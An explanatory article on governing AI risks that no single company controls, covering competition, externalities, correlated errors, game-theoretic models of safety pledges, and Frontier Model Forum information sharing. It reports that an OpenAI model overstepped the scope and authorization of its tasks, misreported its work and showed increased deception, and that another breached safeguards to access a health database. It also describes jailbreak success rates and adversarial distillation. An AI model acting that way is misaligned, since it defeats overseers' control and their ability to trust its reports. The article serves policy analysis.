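# Industry coalitions, independent assurance and investor action on AI risks that no single company can control

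## Why some AI risks are beyond any one company's control

Industry coalitions, independent assurance and investor action are ways of dealing with AI risks that no company can deal with alone. They concern above all the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these companies has safeguards for its own models, staff and products: it tests models, limits access to them and decides which to release. Such safeguards are firm-level controls. Some risks remain even where the controls work well, because the harm arises from many companies' actions together or spreads across them. The name for a risk of wide harm of this kind is systemic risk. (The EU AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

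An AI risk can be beyond one company's control for four reasons. Competition may push the company to cut safety work. The harm may fall on outsiders, or cost more than the company could pay. Many systems may have the same weakness because they share models, data or suppliers. And another developer may release a model with similar abilities.

### What a company can do alone

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists further controls. OpenAI monitors the model's full working record, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before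 answering). It also runs an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as OpenAI intends and can block its use even inside the company. OpenAI also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* gives her reasons. She said the model was less lazy than earlier ones, but it did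 not stay well enough within the scope and authorization of its tasks, and it fell short in how it told users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model also showed more deception than its predecessor.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is about as much as one can ask of a firm-level control. A test found a fault, and the company gave up a launch shortly before its own developer conference. Such controls handle this kind of fault well, because a tendency to overstep instructions belongs to a particular model, and withholding that model keeps the fault away from users. They work less well against a dangerous ability, which other developers can reproduce. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. Outsiders know of the decision through the company's statements and one newspaper's reporting, and they cannot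 tell how many models passed that should have failed.

### Competitive pressure

Safety work takes time, and a company that delays a model by itself bears all the losses from the delay. Everyone shares the benefit, which shrinks if a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each has a reason not to.

The two leading developers were in something like this position in August 2026. OpenAI announced a pause in some model work days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the split could put the companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public.

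The episode is weak evidence that pressure makes companies cut corners, since OpenAI slowed down despite an upcoming share sale and Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards. It is better evidence of what companies can lose by showing restraint. In September the chief executives of both companies joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. Companies that want to slow down, but not alone, would be expected to make such a call, though it is easy to make. Whether rivals can hold each other to a slower pace is a question for both game theory and law.

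A company under this sort of pressure can shorten the testing period by a week or interpret a borderline result generously, and outsiders cannot tell that it has done so. Companies rarely decide openly to drop a test.

### Harm that the company does not pay for

Even a developer with no rivals would have reason to spend too little on safety. Suppose an accident would do damage *L* to other people, its yearly probability is *p*, and the company could pay at most *A* before going bankrupt. The expected damage to other people is *p* × *L* a year, but if *L* is larger than *A*, the company's expected loss is at most *p* × *A*.

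If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and could pay at most $100 billion, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year and the company's is $100 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million a year would be worth more than three times its price to society, but the company would lose money by buying it. These numbers are illustrative and the model is crude. It leaves out reputation, regulation and the wish of many staff to do no harm, all of which push spending on safeguards up. It also leaves out the chance that courts never make the company pay for damage it could afford, which pushes spending down. Pooled insurance is one way to raise the amount a company can pay.

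An AI model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The Milwaukee Sun mentions an experimental OpenAI model that breached safeguards and accessed the database of Australia's health system.

A company may also overlook risks that it should be looking for. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draws on older research into industry self-regulation. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal concluded that firms lack the independence to monitor themselves credibly, even when they are sincere about it. Kenneth Bamberger found that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want companies to look for. Other scholars reply that leaving risk management to companies is the only realistic option because they have nearly all the expertise and money. The essay argues that developers' expertise is necessary but not sufficient. This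 seems right, because a developer knows its model far better than any outsider does but knows much less about the hospital or power grid where somebody will use it.

### The same weakness in many systems

A company that assesses its own model learns how often that model fails, but not whether other companies' models fail on the same inputs. For a bank or government that relies on several models, shared failures can matter more than how often any one model fails. Models from different companies can fail together because their developers may train them on overlapping data, copy each other's designs or run them on the same cloud services.

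*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

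This weakens the common practice of using one model to check another. Such a check raises an alarm only where the models disagree, so on that leaderboard it would have missed 60% of the cases in which both were wrong. Buying from a second supplier therefore gives less protection than it appears to. The study is evidence against the assumption that models from different suppliers make different mistakes, though part of the agreement may come from questions with an especially tempting wrong answer, and errors on multiple-choice tests are quite different from failures of safeguards.

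The Knight essay argues more broadly that even if each company reduces the hazards of its own component, total harm may not fall, because much of it comes from how components interact. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities responded to the flood with a $14.5 billion flood control system. But the broken levee was only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths, and crumbling infrastructure and depleted public services had also contributed.

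### Similar models from other developers

A company can keep a dangerous ability from the public only while nobody else offers it. Open-weight models are the main limit on this, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters (weights). Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or enforce safeguards on them.

In 2026, Anthropic could limit access to its own model but not to a competitor's model with similar abilities. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the restricted release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,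 reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), had similarly strong abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined GLM-5.3 that month and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

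Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber abilities, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Earlier that year, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months for two older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so comparing their figures does not show whether the gap is still narrowing.

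The gap is shorter across abilities in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Barry's estimate implies that when a company's model gains a dangerous new cyber ability, restricting access to it gives roughly half a year of protection. That period starts when the best closed models reach the ability, so a company that gets there three months after the leader has three or four months left. A rival that sells the same ability with weak safeguards can end the period sooner.

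How much the half-year head start helps depends on how fast defenders work. Finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, and the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. In another study on Epoch's list, from late October, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. If fixes take three months to reach most users, defenders lose half of their head start.

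Defenders had several months' use of Anthropic's model before the restriction on access expired. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore went too far in arguing in June that the closing gap had already made the dispute over access pointless. A developer that restricts each new model in turn can keep giving defenders a lead of about the same length, but it cannot lengthen that lead by itself. On Raschka's figures, an agreement among American companies alone could not lengthen it either, because Kimi, the open-weight leader, comes from a Chinese developer.

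### What coalitions, assurance and investors could add

Coalitions of developers most directly address competition, because no company falls behind by waiting if its rivals accept the same delay. They can also help with shared weaknesses, since a company that finds an attack on its own model can warn others whose models may have the same flaw. They do much less about similar models released by developers outside the coalition, unless those developers join.

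Assurance is justified confidence in a claim about safety or security, based on evidence that someone has checked. It is third-party assurance if the checker is independent of both the company and its customers. It usually takes the form of an audit, which checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For GPT-6.1 Astra, an auditor could have asked whether the tests measured what OpenAI took them to measure and whether the standard for passing had changed since the previous model. Assurance therefore helps against competitive pressure, because it can reveal unannounced cuts to safety work and lets rivals see whether others are keeping a promise. An auditor who works for several developers may notice a weakness that they share, and insurers can use audit findings to set a price on harm to outsiders. Assurance does not cover developers that never hire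 an auditor.

Investors matter mainly for harm that a company does to others. A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension fund, whose holdings span so much of the economy that harm one company does to others lowers its own returns. Suppose such a fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer in the example above, and that half of the expected $1 billion in yearly damage would fall on listed companies. The fund would bear $3 million of the safeguard's $300 million yearly cost and avoid $5 million in damage. It should therefore want the safeguard, which the developer would refuse if it considered only its own accounts. A fund that owns several competing developers also gains little when one of them beats another by cutting safety work. The fund has no such reason to prevent harm that never affects share prices.

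Experts favoured some of these measures before most of them were well developed. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information received the highest ratings, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. For measures taken before release, the figures were 62% to 87% for third-party audits and 70% to 86% for a company's own risk assessment, so the experts did not rate outside checks above internal ones.

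The survey recorded opinions, and only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, worked in industry. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. Voluntary schemes usually meet none of these conditions, so the percentages are probably too high for them.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) assumed in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, written for the think tank RAND, that governments acting alone are unlikely to manage AI risks in time. They reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and drew on five tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a scenario. They saw three roles for business and civil society: managing technical risks inside companies, shaping incentives through markets and networks, and supporting social stability and public trust while AI changes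 society. To shape incentives, they proposed that large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry consortia write safety criteria into their contracts, the checks they make before investing and the assurance they ask for. Good risk management would then help developers win business, and common standards would spread from one sector to the next. Cibralic and colleagues chose actions that are feasible under existing law and market conditions. Their interviews and exercises are reasonable evidence of feasibility, but they cannot show that a developer would change its behaviour in response.

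## When rival companies keep to safety commitments

How a developer responds to pressure for safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, gives fairly exact conditions under which a company keeps a promise that costs it money. Coalitions, audits, insurance and shareholder pressure work largely by helping to meet those conditions.

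### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to finish certain safety tests before every release. Each can keep the promise or cheat by skipping tests. The table shows their earnings in two possible situations, in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: B keeps | Prisoner's dilemma: B cheats | Stag hunt: B keeps | Stag hunt: B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
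| **A keeps** | 30, 30 | 5, 40 | 30, 30 | 5, 25 |
| **A cheats** | 40, 5 | 15, 15 | 25, 5 | 15, 15 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A earns 10 more by cheating whatever company B does (40 rather than 30 if B keeps the safety promise, 15 rather than 5 if B cheats). B faces the same choice, so both cheat and earn 15 each, though they could have earned 30 each by keeping the promise. In the stag hunt, a company that cheats while its rival keeps the promise earns only 25, perhaps because customers avoid products that nobody has tested properly. Each company then earns more by doing whatever its rival does.

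In a stag hunt, a company does better by keeping its promise if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If A thinks that B will keep the promise with probability *p*, keeping it earns A 30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average and cheating earns 25*p* + 15(1 − *p*), so A should keep it once *p* exceeds two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating earns A 10 more whatever the value of *p*. A joint pledge can therefore bring about cooperation in a stag hunt by raising each company's confidence in the other, but it can't do so in a prisoner's dilemma unless it changes the payoffs.

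Executives' public statements do not settle which game their companies are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Companies would give that answer in either game, because in both they prefer 30 each to 15 each. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. That remark fits the prisoner's dilemma better, since a stag hunt needs no enforcement.

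### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put the comparison in general form. Let *a* be what a company earns if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cheats alone and *d* if both cheat. It should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Their five factors each concern one of these quantities:

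- High trust: the company thinks its rival is likely to cooperate (*p* is high).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot from cooperating (*a* is high).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone does not lose much (*b* is not too low).
- Low advantage: a company that cheats alone does not gain much (*c* is low).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both cheat (*d* is low).

When two developers are almost level, *c* is higher, because a small cut in testing can decide who leads. Liability for accidents lowers *c* and *d*. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make a drug company pay for more of the harm it does.

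Askell and colleagues also say their table leaves out partial cooperation and companies that neglect safety without having decided to. It leaves out agreements too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. Under such an agreement, rivals cannot respond to a breach and *p* means little.

### Detection and penalties

A prisoner's dilemma needs something that makes cheating less profitable. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the probability that somebody detects it and *F* the penalty that follows. A company that cares only about its earnings expects *G* − *qF* from cheating and nothing extra from compliance. It therefore complies when

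*q* × *F* > *G*.

If a company gains 10 by cheating and faces a penalty of 30 when caught, a detection probability of 0.2 makes the expected penalty 6, so the company cheats. If the probability rises to 0.5, perhaps because auditors now check the tests, the expected penalty is 15 and the company complies. The break-even probability is one-third. At the original probability of 0.2, a penalty above 50 would also be enough to deter cheating. Better detection avoids two problems with large penalties, which are that a company cannot pay more than it has and that courts and rivals hesitate to impose ruinous ones.

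The condition assumes that a cheater keeps its gain after detection. If it must also give up the gain, the break-even probability falls to 10/40, or one-quarter. The penalty can be lost revenue instead of a fine. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer whose unsafe work is discovered earns nothing in that round because customers do not adopt its product.

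The effect of a penalty depends on who imposes it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an outside enforcer with a detection rate of 0.5 takes an average of 15 from every cheater. Cheating then earns 25 if the rival keeps its promise and 0 if the rival cheats too, so keeping the promise is better in either case. If the companies have to punish each other, the penalty probably lapses when both cheat. It then reduces only the payoff for cheating alone, from 40 to 25, which turns the game into exactly the stag hunt in the table, so the companies still need to trust each other.

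Rivals can also punish cheating by withdrawing their own cooperation. Suppose that A and B face the prisoner's dilemma at every release, that *w* is the chance of another round each time, and that B will cheat forever once it sees A cheat. A expects 30/(1 − *w*) from keeping its promise and 40 + 15*w*/(1 − *w*) from cheating, so it keeps the promise if *w* is above 0.4. If B takes two rounds to notice, A gains more from cheating, so *w* has to be above 0.63 even though B is certain to detect it.

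### Racing to the Precipice

So far the gain from cheating has been fixed, but in a race it depends on how close the rivals are and how much they mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losers' precautions don't reduce that risk. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

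When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With full enmity and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

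The most surprising result concerns information. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so a narrow leader takes few precautions. Knowing rivals' progress therefore increases the danger when enmity is high and skill matters a good deal (middle row). With less enmity, it can make the race safer than when each team knows only its own capability (bottom row), but the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

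This is not a case against openness between AI companies, because the teams in the model act once and cannot make agreements or punish anyone. They can use news of a rival only to decide how much risk to take. When companies deal with each other repeatedly, a company can also use that news to slow down on condition that its rival does.

### When companies can watch and respond

Two models from 2026 add that possibility. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

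The outcome depends on the effective hazard rate, the model's measure of how dangerous racing is. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing (keeping level with safety research). Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by departing from it, and unconditional racing is not. Between these boundaries, pacing and unconditional racing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

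A large enough shared danger can keep firms to their safety commitments as a penalty would, even if they care only about profit. This differs substantially from the earlier model, but it depends on both firms having the same view of the danger. A firm that thinks its rival is exaggerating will behave as if the danger were below the lower boundary.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal models stay secret for a time *L*, it can race and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if *L* is below a certain maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten *L*.

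*Racing to Ruin* models two rival firms, assuming that a firm that stops racing cannot restart and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the delay is too long, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. In one worked example, this can happen when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. In the same example, with trust fairly low, two firms can agree to stop together as long as the average delay is above about 2.3 units. With shorter delays that agreement fails, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls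 below about 0.6. A modest gain in transparency could therefore do harm that a large gain would undo.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players based their choices on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This also supports the idea of conditional cooperation, but people playing a simplified game risk far less than a company does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on whether the safety measures that several developers have voluntarily adopted work in the long term.

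### Large groups, outsiders and a final prize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of what benefits all their members. Suppose a safeguard costs one company 10 and brings benefits worth 40, shared equally among all companies. If there are two companies, the one that buys the safeguard gets back 20, but if there are five, it would get back only 8, less than the safeguard costs, so it does not buy. Each member's contribution is also harder to notice in a large group. Olson concluded that large groups usually need coercion or separate rewards for those who contribute.

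*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar effect. In its model, companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI models more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, but arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. To accept another month of delay, each company requires a cut in cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) of 0.050 when there are two companies, 0.083 when there are three and 0.106 when there are four. Under a common rule that maximised their joint earnings, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. As the number of companies grows from two to four, the share of computing power spent on capabilities rises from 11% to 50% and then to the model's ceiling of 95%.

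These results assume that total hazard stays constant as companies join. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, companies may spend a smaller share on research, but total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms and also finds that the firms shift toward speed. Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them.

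The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that groups can do better than Olson feared. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without a central authority. The successful ones had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Where farmers took turns with irrigation water, the next farmer in line could see whether a neighbour was taking too much.

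AI developers have no such boundary. Of the 164 frontier models from 2025 sampled in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, American organisations released 68 and Chinese organisations 79. An agreement among American companies alone would have left out more than half of these models. Outsiders reduce the benefit of the members' restraint and increase what members lose by it. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds all three.

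These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the reward for speed so that three companies would choose the 50% research share. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

Ostrom's farmers also expected to remain neighbours. If companies expect one of them to win a decisive prize, the threat of retaliation loses its force, because the winner may not need anyone's cooperation afterwards. In the repeated game above, *w* drops below 0.4 as the prize gets close. If both companies know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid AI progress could create this sort of one-shot game.

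### Whether there is a prize to win

Many critics deny that AI development is a winner-take-all race. An essay in Lawfare on competition between the United States and China points out that the contest has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge. Askell and colleagues accepted that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, and that AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Today's market does not look winner-take-all either. *Artificial Intelligence* puts the largest provider's share at 19% on OpenRouter, a platform that routes users' requests to different models. But this figure covers one platform at one time, and it cannot show what a much more capable future system would be worth to the company that built it first.

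Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that racing may be a bad bet even for a selfish developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma model, arguing that racing adds to the risks, provokes opponents to race and may win less than its supporters expect. If so, the 40 in the payoff table is too high. If the true figure is below 30, and executives believe it is, developers are in a stag hunt and need reassurance more than penalties.

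Companies could still move too fast without any prize for speed. When Gan makes the prize independent of arrival dates, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. That is still twice the 6% under a common rule, because each company ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Instant and complete copying would solve this too, because no company could get ahead, and in the model all of them slow to the common pace. In practice, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so the leader still gets a head start, and the copies reach developers who have made no safety commitments.

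## Sharing threat and incident information between companies

A company gives up much less by warning a rival about an attack than by slowing development alongside it. If OpenAI finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, it can tell Google without delaying any product, and Google may do the same in return. But the warning also reveals a weakness, so companies withhold such information if they fear that a competitor, regulator or court will use it against them.

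Frontier developers exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information.

### From one company's discovery to another's defences

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets Claude to give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can share three kinds of information:

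- Vulnerabilities: flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

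The jailbreak itself is a vulnerability. If Anthropic finds in its logs that a criminal group is using it, details of the group count as threat information. If the jailbroken model proves more capable in virology than anyone expected, that is a capability of concern. The agreement would not cover a chatbot's bad legal advice, because the Forum restricts it to severe dangers specific to frontier AI.

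Anthropic decides whether to send the warning, which only other members can receive. The Forum tries to reach the teams that build the relevant defences. In early trials, after Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers doing the same work at other companies.

The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what members could share and what legal protection they needed. It describes the result only in general terms, as a legal and technical system that keeps exchanges confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. Its public accounts leave out who reviews a warning, how long the review takes and what happens to a member that leaks one. A warning delayed two weeks by legal review is of little use against a jailbreak already circulating online.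 The legal limits are also unsettled. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways a company can use a warning it receives. When Google receives the warning, it may, for instance, try the jailbreak on its own model, strengthen its filters, look out for similar prompts or generate training data to fix the weakness. Every use has to serve safety or security, so under that wording Google could not use news of Claude's unexpected skill in virology to build the same skill into Gemini.

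That restriction is hard to enforce because researchers cannot forget what they have read. It matters most for capabilities of concern, since news of a rival's new ability also shows how far ahead the rival is. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such knowledge can lead teams to take fewer precautions. News of a jailbreak poses much less of that risk, so members have good reason to treat the two kinds of information differently.

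Google may also do nothing. The agreement permits members to use a warning, but the Forum's description of it includes no requirement to fix the flaw.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity, and to build datasets for testing how models respond. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

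It gave no example of an improvement and did not publish how many warnings members had sent, how many members had sent one or how quickly recipients had acted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from 31 July 2026, lists no further progress update. The evidence that members exchange information is therefore fairly good, but only an organisation that they fund has said that the exchange changes what they do.

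The Forum could publish better evidence without revealing any secrets. Each company that receives a shared jailbreak could test it on its own model immediately and again a month later, and the Forum could publish the combined success rates. If the rate fell from 40% to 5%, for example, outsiders would learn a lot about how well the system works without learning anything about the jailbreak. The Forum has already produced a shared framework for rating the severity of cyber safeguard bypasses, so it could also publish the number of warnings at each severity level.

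Even if the system works well, its effect is limited because xAI and all the Chinese developers are outside it. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. Until it succeeds, an attacker blocked by all six members can turn to a model with weaker protection, such as GLM-5.3.

### Copying a model through its outputs

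In April 2026, Forum members OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum for a new purpose, sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It is common and often harmless, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The Forum calls it adversarial when somebody does it covertly, usually against the developer's terms of use.

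Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes copiers who ask a model to write out its reasoning, improve a draft chain of thought or explain how it would grade an answer, but honest users make all of these requests too, so the content of the requests doesn't help much either. A company has to link accounts to find a copying campaign. Sharing information helps if the copiers spread their accounts over several companies, because each company would otherwise see only part of the pattern.

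This may protect the public because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that rival states could use copied abilities against the United States, and that criminals could too once somebody released the copy openly. An article in Just Security also warns that abilities extracted from American models could reach China's military. If copying helps open-weight models catch up, preventing it would also give defenders more than the half-year or so they have now before a new cyber ability becomes freely available.

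How much it would lengthen that period depends on how much of the open models' progress comes from copying, which cannot be determined from a count of exchanges. Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on cyber ability, was not among the three companies that Anthropic named.

The members' commercial interest is clearer. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that many Chinese models allegedly trained on American ones are cheaper or free. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said researchers largely accept distillation as long as the aim is not to build a commercial competitor.

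The effort protects both safety and commercial interests, but it protects commercial interests more reliably because it targets violations of the terms of service, which are only loosely related to danger. It would target a company that copied Claude and added excellent safeguards, but not one that distilled a dangerous open-weight model under a permissive licence, because the Forum counts that as authorised.

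### Sharing, reporting and response

Suppose the virus jailbreak leaks and somebody uses it. Anthropic's incident response over the next few hours is to close accounts, change its filters and perhaps call in outside specialists. It may then have to formally notify a public authority, which is incident reporting. Information sharing means warning other developers, which Anthropic could have done weeks earlier, before anyone had misused the flaw.

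The Forum's May brief warns against confusing voluntary information sharing with mandatory incident reporting or incident response. A law that requires companies to report incidents does not give anyone the staff to respond to them. If telling the Forum about a flaw automatically created a duty to tell a regulator, companies would tell the Forum less.

Some laws already require AI developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

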